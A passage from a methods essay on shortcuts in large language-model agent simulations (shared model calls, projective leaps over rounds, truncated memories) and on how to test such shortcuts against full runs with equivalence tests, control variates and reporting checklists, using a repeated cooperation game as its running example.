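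Chopra and colleagues compared their archetypes with individual language-model agents, but they could run only 300 individual agents and scaled the results up to the whole city. The archetypes forecast unemployment with a mean squared error of 24.6, compared with 57.0 for the 300 agents. Simple rules applied to all 8.4 million residents also had a lower error than the 300 agents, at 41.1. The comparison therefore shows the value of simulating the whole population, but it does not show that sharing calls is harmless.

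TopoSim's errors were larger for individuals than for the group. Only 32% of the agents in the 50-agent society and 54% in the 500-agent society had exactly the same opinions throughout as in the full run. In a test against real discussions on the Chinese platform Weibo, grouping alone followed the real trend at first but then drifted away. Xu and colleagues suggest that the errors from sharing may accumulate, which would be a particular concern in long experiments.

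### Histories that make every agent unique

Chopra (2025), in *Large Population Models*, states the assumption behind archetypes, which is that people's circumstances differ widely but they often make decisions in similar ways. This is plausible when a decision depends on age, income and news that everyone receives. It is less plausible in a repeated game, where decisions also depend on who did what to whom.

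If an agent remembers only whether each of nine partners contributed in the last round, there are 2⁹, or 512, possible memories. With three rounds there are 2²⁷, or about 134 million. Ten agents will soon all have different histories, and sharing language-model calls between them then saves no calls unless the software ignores some of the differences. If it does, an agent that a partner has just helped could receive an answer meant for an agent that the same partner has cheated.

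Small samples can also distort a group's behavior. Suppose each agent of one type has a 5% chance of defecting, and the software estimates this chance from three answers. There is an 86% chance that none of the answers will be a defection, in which case no agent of that type will defect. Otherwise the software will set the probability to at least a third. In a group of 1,000 such agents, either nobody or more than 300 would defect, instead of about 50.

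### Agents that defect together

Sharing an answer, as in TopoSim, also makes agents act alike. Suppose ten agents each defect with a probability of 10% per round, and cooperation collapses if at least five defect at once. If they decide independently, at least five defect in 0.16% of rounds, so cooperation lasts about 600 rounds on average. If they form two groups of five that each share a model call, that rises to 19% of rounds, and cooperation lasts about five rounds on average. A researcher might conclude that the society is fragile, although each agent still has only a 10% chance of defecting per round.

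In other games, acting identically looks like skilled coordination. Agents that share a call always succeed when everyone has to choose the same meeting place. But they can't take turns, and they can't fill an unpleasant job that needs exactly one volunteer, because either all of them volunteer or none do.

AgentTorch draws a separate action for each agent, which avoids this problem if the estimated probabilities are accurate. But this method doesn't reproduce coordination that the agents would have achieved by talking to each other.

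### Auditing the shared answers

APS estimates the error from grouping by calling the model for a random sample of the agents that received a shared answer. In a society of 1,000 agents, for example, the software might call the model for 100 and derive the other 900 agents' decisions from those answers, predicting that 80% of the society will contribute. It then calls the model for a random 90 of the 900. The shared answers predicted 72 contributors in this sample, but the model's answers give only 63. The prediction was nine too high for a tenth of the group, which scales to about 90 for all 900, so the corrected share for the society is 71%.

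This correction reduced the divergence in a 10,000-agent test from 0.075 to 0.019 with the same total number of calls. In another comparison, separate calls for unusual agents reduced it from 0.022 to 0.011.

However, the correction changes only the reported total. The 900 agents keep their uncorrected decisions, and their neighbors see those decisions in the next round. In the example, the researcher would report 71% cooperation while the agents responded to 80%. The higher rate could sustain cooperation that would otherwise have declined.

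In an eight-round test, the divergence peaked at 0.094 and ended at 0.015, so the errors did not build up steadily. Zheng and colleagues also tried a scenario about coordinating an evacuation, in which APS matched 85% of the agents' answers in the full run. This scenario is closer to cooperation than most opinion questions are, but the agents still chose from a list of responses instead of playing for payoffs.

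Small groups have little to gain from these methods. Even with 3,000 agents, APS reduced the number of calls by a factor of only 2.7 compared with a full run, and a group of ten has few similar agents.

### Leaping over rounds

A society can also alternate between full simulation and a cheap projection. Kevrekidis, Gear and colleagues, in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation*, developed this approach for systems such as chemical reactions, where researchers can simulate the individual particles but have no equation for the system as a whole. Applied to a cooperation experiment, it works as follows:

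1. Choose a few numbers that describe the society, such as its cooperation rate.
2. Run a short burst of full simulation and calculate these numbers from the agents' actions ("restriction").
3. Estimate how fast the numbers are changing, and extend the trend over many rounds without simulating them.
4. Construct a detailed society that matches the projected numbers ("lifting").
5. Run it briefly so that unrealistic details can settle ("healing"), then repeat from step 2.

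The simplest projection is a straight line. If y is the cooperation rate at the end of the burst, s is its change per round and M is the number of skipped rounds, the projected rate is y + M·s.

Suppose the cooperation rate falls from 0.60 to 0.58 over 20 full rounds, a decline of 0.001 per round. After a leap of 80 rounds at that pace, the rate is 0.58 − 80 × 0.001 = 0.50. Only 20 of every 100 rounds need model calls, which cuts the number of calls by 80%.

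But the leap passes 0.55 after 30 of the skipped rounds, and that could be a tipping point. Suppose the remaining cooperators then begin to give up, so that the rate falls by 0.02 per round. In a full run, cooperation would reach zero by round 78. The projection still has it at 0.50 in round 100, so the collapse would come almost 50 rounds late. The leap could also miss a recovery. A drop below 0.55 might lead the agents to agree on fines that restore cooperation, but the leap would skip that agreement and restart the society at 0.50, when it might be too late.

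The experimenter can check for a tipping point by starting short bursts at several rates between 0.58 and 0.50. Four bursts of 20 rounds would take as many rounds as the leap saved, so the check is worthwhile only if the results help with many later leaps.

Random variation is an even greater obstacle in small groups. If ten agents each cooperate with probability of about 0.6, independently in each round, the group's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 0.15. A line fitted to 20 such rounds predicts the rate in round 100 with a standard error of 0.54, which makes the prediction useless. With 1,000 agents, the standard error is 0.05. Averaging 100 copies of the ten-agent group would be just as precise, but each leap would require 2,000 full rounds to skip 80.

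The method also assumes that details settle much faster than the projected numbers change. In a gas, the particles' individual movements soon stop mattering, but grudges between agents may last for hundreds of rounds. Kevrekidis and colleagues note that such slowly changing quantities may have to be projected too. In a group of ten, that could mean 90 more numbers, one for each agent's attitude toward each of the others.

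Researchers are still developing the method, for instance in *Generalised projective integration scheme in equation-free multiscale modelling* (2026). E and Vanden-Eijnden (2008) complained in *Some Critical Issues for the "Equation-Free" Approach to Multiscale Modeling* that vague papers made the algorithms hard to understand in detail. For language-model agents, lifting is the step that most needs a precise description.

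### Memories of rounds nobody simulated

The return problem is that, after the leap, ten agents with a history window of ten rounds need a record of rounds 91 to 100, which never took place. The projection supplies only a cooperation rate of 0.50, or five cooperators per round. There are 252 ways to choose five agents out of ten, so there are about 10²⁴ possible records of ten rounds. Real agents would respond very differently to a record in which the same five agents exploit the other five every time than to one in which everyone takes turns.

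If the agents keep their old memories instead, they will remember a cooperation rate of about 0.58 and may continue from there, which undoes the leap. If the software invents a record, that record may determine what the agents do next. Similarly, in the memory experiments by Liu and colleagues, invented histories of cooperation made agents more cooperative.

The problem is milder in disease models because simulated patients don't need to remember who broke a promise. *Equation-free modeling of evolving diseases* applied the same cycle of healing, projection and lifting to simulated individuals.

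A healing period may not correct a badly constructed society. *Towards an efficient multiscale modeling of low-dimensional reactive systems* (2012) compared ways of reconstructing the details of a simulated chemical system. The system returned to the right behavior after a healing time of about 1/300 of the whole run with one method, but never did with another, even after a very long healing time. In a society with a ten-round window, the invented rounds leave the prompt after ten rounds, but a feud they started can continue.

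*Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the return problem by not giving agents a personal past. In its system, M²Sim, a small trained network predicts how opinions are distributed across the population at each step and generates an opinion for each person taking part in that step. A language model then writes the person's comment or repost. Agents don't have to return from a leap, because the system never skips a step and generates the participants' opinions anew each time.

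This worked well for long online discussions. When M²Sim simulated entire Weibo events, its divergence from the real data was 0.31, compared with 1.25 for an earlier system that tracked the public mood only as a written summary. For events in which opinion reversed, the figures were 0.54 and 1.64. But M²Sim learned from records of real discussions, and an invented society has no such records. Its participants also can't repay a favor or hold a grudge, because M²Sim carries nothing over for any individual from one step to the next. The design might suit a crowd of strangers who meet only once, but not a repeated game between the same ten agents.

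For such a game, having a simple rule fitted to each agent play the skipped rounds would be safer. The software would then have a complete record of who contributed and what everyone earned, and it could return to full simulation as soon as contributions changed unexpectedly. The record would still lack any promises, threats or apologies from those 80 rounds, and the agents would have to continue their relationships without them.

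## Testing a shortcut against a full run

An experimenter who cuts each agent's history to ten rounds, or lets fitted rules play 80 rounds out of every 100, can learn what this does to the results by running the same experiment without the shortcut. A fair test takes five steps:

1. Name the claim that the shortcut has to preserve.
2. Repeat the full run several times to see how much its results vary by themselves.
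3. Fix a tolerance, the largest error that would leave the claim intact.
4. Run the experiment with and without the shortcut from matched starting points.
5. Compare the paths of the runs, the timing of events, the variation between runs and the agents' individual strategies, as well as the final averages.

The experimenter should choose the claim and the tolerance before running the shortcut, because it is easy to find a tolerance that fits results already seen.

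### Which claim the shortcut has to preserve

*Parallelization Strategies for Spatial Agent-Based Models* (2015) summarizes three standards that Axtell and colleagues proposed for comparing two versions of a simulation. This section illustrates them with the running example.

| Standard | What the two versions must share | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical identity | Every number | Ben stops contributing in round 212 |
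| Distributional equivalence | The spread of outcomes over many runs | A fifth of groups collapse within 1,000 rounds |
| Relational alignment | The direction in which outcomes respond to a change | Fines raise contributions |

Language-model agents cannot achieve numerical identity, because even two full runs from the same checkpoint soon diverge. *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015) adds that two simulations involving chance can have the same dynamics without being numerically identical. Relational alignment is the easiest to achieve. For example, a shortcut that lowers cooperation by ten points in every condition would make an estimate of average cooperation wrong but still show that fines help. Any claim should concern an outcome that randomly acting agents would not produce, which Itkin checked with coin flips.

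The claim also has to be specific to a model. The memory experiments of Liu and colleagues suggest that a two-round memory window in the prisoner's dilemma would pass a test with GPT-OSS-120B but fail badly with GPT-OSS-20B. Taillandier and colleagues want researchers to check that patterns hold across random seeds, paraphrased prompts and different models before using those patterns even to form hypotheses.

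### How much full runs vary

A single full run is a poor reference because repeated runs of the same world can share an overall structure but differ in nearly every relationship. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation when they replaced the rules in ten classic simulations with language models. They scored each run on how closely its outcomes matched the average of the rule-based version, with 1 being an exact match. The rule-based runs scored 0.911 against their own average, and the language models scored 0.885 to 0.900. Most of the gap between 0.90 and 1 is therefore ordinary variation between runs, but without the rule-based score for comparison it would look like a 10% error.

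Scoring higher than the rule-based runs is not necessarily better. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did so on the minority game, in which players try to be on the less popular side, because their runs stayed closer to the average than the rule-based runs did. That may mean the language models varied too little.

Estimating the spread takes more runs than estimating an average. If ten full runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.07 to 0.18. With five runs, it is 0.06 to 0.29.

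The ten agents in each run are not ten independent observations, because they react to each other. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had eight copies of one model, differing only in a private briefing, discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Afterwards, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted much more than those of copies that had the same briefings but had not talked. Treating the eight agents as independent would overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, so they could carry as little information as about four independent agents.

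This factor is 1 + (k − 1)c, where k is the number of agents per run and c is the correlation between agents in the same run. In a game with retaliation, c could be far higher than in a budget discussion. If c were 0.5, the factor for ten agents would be 5.5, so the ten agents would count as fewer than two independent observations. The experimenter should therefore calculate one result per run and compare those results.

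Three shortcut runs and three full runs are too few to show a difference at the 0.05 level with an exact two-sided test. Zheng, Luo and Luu point out that there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so the p value can never be below 0.10. With four runs of each kind there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p value is 0.03.

### An equivalence test with invented data

Suppose full runs average 0.62 cooperation and shortcut runs 0.57, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. The experimenter has set the tolerance at 0.10.

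If an ordinary significance test shows no significant difference between the shortcut and the full run, the shortcut may be accurate, or the experimenter may have run too few simulations to detect the error. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the error is within set limits. *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, explains the usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests. The first tests whether the error is above the lower limit, here −0.10, and the second tests whether it is below the upper limit, +0.10. The shortcut passes only if the data rule out errors at or beyond both limits.

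Instead of running two tests at the 5% level, one can more simply check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains that the two methods are equivalent.

| Runs of each kind | Standard error | 90% interval for the difference | p value of an ordinary test | Equivalent within 0.10? |
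|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | −0.13 to 0.03 | 0.28 | Not shown |
| 40 | 0.022 | −0.09 to −0.01 | 0.03 | Yes |

With ten runs of each kind, the ordinary test detects no difference, but the interval extends to −0.13, so the shortcut could be lowering cooperation by more than the tolerance. With 40 runs, the shortcut is equivalent within the tolerance but slightly biased. Both findings belong in the paper, because a five-point bias that is harmless for one claim may be serious for another that someone later tests with the same software.

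Isager and Fitzgerald extend the procedure to three-sided testing, which can also show that an effect lies outside the tolerance. For example, an interval from −0.19 to −0.12 would justify rejecting the shortcut. The ten-run result does not justify either accepting or rejecting it.

Small tests also often reject good shortcuts. With ten runs of each kind, an unbiased shortcut would pass only about 40% of the time. An 80% chance of passing requires about 18 runs of each kind if the shortcut is unbiased and about 50 if its true bias is 0.05. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of runs needed for an unbiased shortcut.

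Forty full runs of the running example would take 100 billion input tokens, or about $27,600 on Claude Fable 5.1 with caching. There are two ways to reduce this:

- Shortcut runs are cheap, so the experimenter can run many more of them. Twenty full runs and 400 shortcut runs are almost as precise as 40 of each.
- Matched starts remove some of the luck. Each pair of runs uses the same personas, balances and scheduled events, or branches from the same checkpoint. If the correlation between paired results is ρ, the number of runs needed falls to 1 − ρ times the original. With ρ = 0.5, 20 pairs do the work of 40 separate runs of each kind.

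The prompts in the shortcut run and the full run have to be identical except for what the shortcut is meant to change. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting the same persona as prose, a list or a table changed cooperation by as much as 76 points. If the shortcut's software also reformats the personas, either change could explain a difference in cooperation between the runs.

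If the claim is that fines raise cooperation, the experimenter needs full and shortcut runs, each with and without fines, to compare the effect of fines in the full runs with their effect in the shortcut runs. Estimating the difference between these effects as precisely as a difference between just two groups takes twice as many runs in each of the four groups.

### What a matching average can hide

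Two societies can have the same average cooperation rate but differ in most other ways. In a society of ten agents with a 60% average, six might always cooperate while four never do, or all ten might cooperate 60% of the time. If each society expelled its four least cooperative members, cooperation would rise to 100% in the first and stay at 60% in the second.

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind between language models and people. They repeated a large human experiment in which each player in a network plays the prisoner's dilemma with all of its neighbors. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbors each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbors. In a second version of each, the links changed every round. They tried nine open models on the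 lattice and continued with Llama 4, whose average came closest to the human one.

| Network | Average cooperation, people | Average cooperation, agents | Spread between individuals, people | Spread between individuals, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Uneven network | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Lattice, changing links | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Uneven network, changing links | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

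The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates. The agents' average cooperation rates were within ten points of the human averages, and cooperation fell early and then leveled off, as it did among people. But cooperation rates varied much less among individual agents than among people in three of the four cases. On the uneven network with fixed links and the lattice with changing links, a hypothetical population cooperating at random at the human average rate matched the human spread better than the agents did.

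The agents also followed different rules from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given its own last move and the share of its neighbors that had just cooperated. On the fixed lattice, the agents' probabilities after a cooperative move differed from the human ones by about 0.39 on average. After a defection, the agents' probability of cooperating changed in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbors cooperated. Twenty repeated runs gave nearly the same curves, so chance doesn't explain the mismatch. Making a fifth of the players act at random brought some measures closer to the human data but did not correct the rules.

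The match in averages was weak evidence because the researchers had chosen the model for that match. Similarly, once an experimenter has adjusted a shortcut until its average agrees with the full run, that average can no longer serve as a test of the shortcut.

A shortcut can reproduce every agent's average behavior and still reverse the effect of a treatment. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Bias Cascade* with a small example. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again, and they succeed if their second choices match. Player 1 always repeats its first choice. Without the treatment, player 2 also repeats its own first choice, so they succeed half the time. The treatment shows player 2 what player 1 chose first. In one system player 2 then copies that choice and they always succeed, while in the other player 2 does the opposite and they always fail. Yet in both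 systems, with or without the treatment, each player chooses 1 exactly half the time in every round.

The test should therefore compare several features of the runs:

- **Paths.** The average in each round shows whether the gap between full and shortcut runs is growing. A gap that reaches 0.05 by round 20 and stays there is less worrying than one that is still widening at round 100.
- **Timing.** Collapse in round 60 and collapse in round 120 both end at zero. In Zhang and colleagues' version of a classic model of segregation, agents reached the same end state in step 12 when they saw only numbers, and in step 18 when the prompt also described moving costs and patience.
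- **Variation between runs.** If half of the full runs end at full cooperation and half at none, a shortcut that always ends at 50% has the right average and is wrong every time. With 40 runs of each kind, the experimenter can detect only large differences in spread, of roughly 40%.
- **Strategies.** The experimenter can calculate how often agents contribute after others have contributed or defected, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did, and how soon they forgive.

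In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most of the studies compared their results with real data, but fewer than half examined the variance.

The shortcut may also affect how much the agents change. In the personality experiment, agents that wrote the same amount of text alone shifted about three quarters as much as agents that held discussions. A trigger that skips most model calls removes much of this writing, so agents might stay closer to their starting personalities than they would in a full run.

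Requiring a shortcut to pass a test on every feature doesn't increase the risk of accepting a bad shortcut, but it makes a good one more likely to fail by chance. A shortcut with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests passes all five only about a third of the time. It is better to choose in advance the one or two features that the claim depends on, and to report the rest without using them to accept or reject the shortcut.

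### When the full run has to stop early

Experimenters can usually compare a shortcut with full runs only over a short horizon, because long runs use so many tokens. Forty full runs of 100 rounds take about 1 billion tokens, less than half as many as one full run of 1,000 rounds. But a shortcut that lowers cooperation by 0.02 points per round would be off by only two points after 100 rounds but by 20 after 1,000.

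Worse, a short test may not use the shortcut at all. For the first 100 rounds, a history window of 100 rounds is identical to the full record, so a test of that length would show perfect agreement. The layered summary described earlier, with a ten-round window and five summaries of ten rounds each, writes its first milestone only after round 60, so a 50-round test would not cover milestones. The experimenter can shrink the layers for the test so that, with a two-round window and summaries of two rounds each, the first milestone appears after round 12. Agents then retain less of the history than they would under the real design, so a pass is encouraging, but a failure is hard to interpret.

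A shortcut can be tested against a full run in a smaller group of agents. If each agent adds 50 tokens per round to the record, the total input grows with the square of the number of agents. A full run of 1,000 rounds takes 225 million tokens with three agents, about one eleventh of what ten agents would need. However, a smaller group also changes the incentives. With a pot factor of 2, each coin returns a fifth of a coin to its giver in a group of ten, but two thirds of a coin in a group of three. Restoring the original return would take a factor of 0.6, and then each contribution would reduce the group's total money. Three agents also can't split into the rival camps that ten might form. Testing groups of three, four and five would at least show whether the shortcut's error grows with group size.

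**Scripted agents provide test cases with known answers.** Suppose each of ten scripts gives ten coins per round until someone gives nothing, and five per round after that. If one script gives nothing in round 20, the group stays at five coins when the scripts can see the full record, but returns to ten in round 31 when they see only the last ten rounds. The test reveals this false forgiveness without any model calls. The same method can test triggers, longer steps and checkpoints over a million rounds.

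Repeated game theory provides more reference points, such as the discount factor of one half at which permanent retaliation begins to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But these checks only test the software and the rules of the game, not how a language model reacts to a shortened history.

The classic simulations that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt also have known outcomes, and the longest ran for 200 steps. But language models deviated most from the rules in the prisoner's dilemma, so good results in traffic or rumor simulations are weak evidence of good results in a cooperation game.

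**Short continuations without the shortcut can test its accuracy in late rounds.** The experimenter saves the shortcut society after round 800, gives the agents the complete record, and runs the next 20 rounds twice, once with the shortcut and once without. Each continuation without the shortcut takes about 81 million tokens, or 3% of a full run. Random audit calls check single decisions, but this test covers short stretches of interaction, so it can catch errors that develop when agents respond to each other.

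However, the check starts from a society that the shortcut produced. If a full run would have collapsed in round 300 and the shortcut prevented it, the continuations at round 800 may still agree perfectly. Zheng and colleagues, who developed the APS method, list this mismatch separately in their error analysis because their audit calls can't repair it. Agents that suddenly regain 800 rounds of memory may also need time to settle, so 20 rounds may mainly show their initial reactions to old grievances.

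### Several strengths of the same shortcut

Most shortcuts have an adjustable strength, such as the length of a history window or the share of decisions that go to the language model. If the results stop changing as the shortcut gets weaker, they may be close to those of a full run. Suppose cooperation in the running example is 0.500 with a window of 10 rounds, 0.560 with 20, 0.590 with 40 and 0.605 with 80. Each doubling of the window raises cooperation by half as much as the previous one, which suggests a limit of about 0.62. One run at each of the four lengths takes 750 million tokens in total, less than a third of a full run, but measuring such small differences would require several runs at each length.

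Convergence can be misleading. Zheng and colleagues simulated a society of 3,000 agents over eight rounds and varied the number of model calls. A full run takes 24,000 calls. The table shows averages over two runs. A divergence of zero means the overall distribution of answers is identical to that of the full run.

| Model calls | Divergence from the full run | Agents whose answer matched |
|---|---|---|
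| 5,300 | 0.021 | 49% |
| 6,500 | 0.018 | 51% |
| 7,700 | 0.020 | 54% |
| 8,900 | 0.018 | 63% |
| 11,300 | 0.011 | 64% |
| 16,200 | 0.006 | 66% |

The divergence hardly changed between 5,300 and 8,900 calls, then fell by two thirds. An experimenter who stopped at 8,900 might have concluded that more calls would not help. The share of matching agents had been rising all along, which is another reason to look at more than the group's overall answers.

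Results can also converge on the wrong value. In a simulation of American consumer confidence, Zhang and colleagues report that the average error fell from 6.10 to 1.72 points when the population grew from 5 to 50 times its core of 5,000 agents. Doubling the larger population reduced the error only to 1.70, so the remaining error had other causes. Some effects are also not smooth. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation dropped between windows of two and five rounds, which nobody could have predicted from its results with windows of one and two.

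### Correcting many cheap runs with a few full ones

If the experimenter can afford a few full runs to the end, a control variate makes better use of them. This is a cheap quantity that rises and falls with the expensive one. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the method to test an expensive agent with the help of a cheaper one. For a simulation, the estimate is

F̄ₙ + β(S̄ₘ − S̄ₙ).

F̄ₙ is the average of n full runs, S̄ₙ is the average of n shortcut runs from the same starts, and S̄ₘ is the average of many more shortcut runs from other starts. The coefficient β sets the size of the correction.

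Suppose ten full runs average 0.64, shortcut runs from the same ten starts average 0.60, and 1,000 other shortcut runs average 0.57. The ten starts were evidently luckier than usual. With β = 0.9, the corrected estimate is 0.64 + 0.9 × (0.57 − 0.60) = 0.613.

Even a badly biased shortcut doesn't bias this estimate, because its bias appears in both shortcut averages and cancels. *Control variates with neural surrogates for uncertainty quantification in kinetic equations* (2026) proves that this holds for any fixed β. A poor choice of β only makes the estimate less precise. *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) explains that the guarantee requires β to be independent of the runs in the final estimate, so the experimenter should set β from separate pilot runs.

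With the best β and very many shortcut runs, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times that of the full runs alone, where ρ is the correlation between full and shortcut runs from the same start. Ten full runs are then as precise as about 50 would be alone if ρ is 0.9, but only about 13 if ρ is 0.5. Matched starts are essential. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) notes that the method reduces variance only if the expensive and cheap models share inputs.

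This is a serious limitation for agent societies, which diverge by chance even from identical starts. If the start accounts for half of the variance in both shortcut and full runs, ρ can't exceed 0.5. Averaging many shortcut runs from each start removes the chance variation in the shortcut results and raises the limit to about 0.71. Ten full runs combined with those averages then give at most the precision of 20 full runs alone.

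Ten full runs of the running example cost about $6,900 on Claude Fable 5.1 with caching, which some research groups can afford. A full run may be impossible for longer experiments, because the record eventually exceeds the model's context limit and every run has to shorten the history. The experimenter can still compare one shortcut with another that removes less of the history, but not with agents that read all of it.

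### People and deployed agents

A full run is a reference only for judging the shortcut. Zheng and colleagues call their full runs a computational target and don't claim that the agents behave like people. If the language model is biased, an accurate shortcut will reproduce the bias. The agents in the networked prisoner's dilemma differed from people even though no shortcut was used. Each prompt covered only the last round, but that was part of the stated design, not a shortcut.

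A shortcut can also make a simulation less like the full run but more like human behavior. In the email study by Miao and colleagues, the fixed schedule was the closest to a full run, but it matched real email worse than the Hawkes process, which took less computation. An experimenter who wants to learn about people therefore needs to compare the shortcut with human data as well.

An experiment on deployed agents may need a reference run that includes the shortcuts those agents already take. Agents in the AI Village, for example, work from notes that they repeatedly rewrite. In a study of how such agents cooperate, the rolling summary is part of the stated design, and a run in which every agent remembers 1,000 rounds word for word would represent agents that nobody has deployed. The experimenter should then test only the shortcuts that the real system doesn't use.

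### What to report

Other researchers can judge a test only if they know exactly what the software did. ODD is the usual template for describing agent-based simulations, but it doesn't cover prompts, memory or the handling of faulty answers. Downes and colleagues add five blocks that cover the agent's architecture, its identity, the models and their settings, each kind of model call, and validation.

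They also reviewed 28 published simulations to see what another researcher would have to guess. The papers did not fully specify 77% of the details about building prompts and interpreting answers, and none fully specified its main model call. In 93% of cases, the paper did not state how often the software failed to interpret an answer. One person made all of these classifications, so the percentages are approximate.

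An easily overlooked detail of the prompt can change a result. Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents try to agree on one of two letters. The original prompt asked the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. With that prompt, 7 of their 20 runs settled on the letter M. When the prompt addressed the model as a player instead, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times faster. Changing the format and order of the agents' memories had no detectable effect, but 20 runs may have been too few to detect a moderate one.

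For a long cooperation experiment with a shortcut, the description should include:

- how many rounds each agent reads, what happens to older ones, and what the software drops first when a prompt is too long
- the exact version of every model, including those that write summaries or stand in for agents
- the trigger, the default action, and the share of decisions that came from each source
- how often the software retried or replaced an unusable answer, and what the other agents saw when it did
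- the number of independent runs, with the variation between runs rather than between agents
- the claim, the tolerance, the number and length of the full runs, and the measured difference with its interval

If the full runs in the invented example had lasted 100 rounds, the last entry would be: "We compared average cooperation in 40 full and 40 shortcut runs of 100 rounds, with a tolerance of 0.10 fixed in advance. The difference was −0.05, with a 90% interval of −0.09 to −0.01. We did not test the shortcut after round 100."
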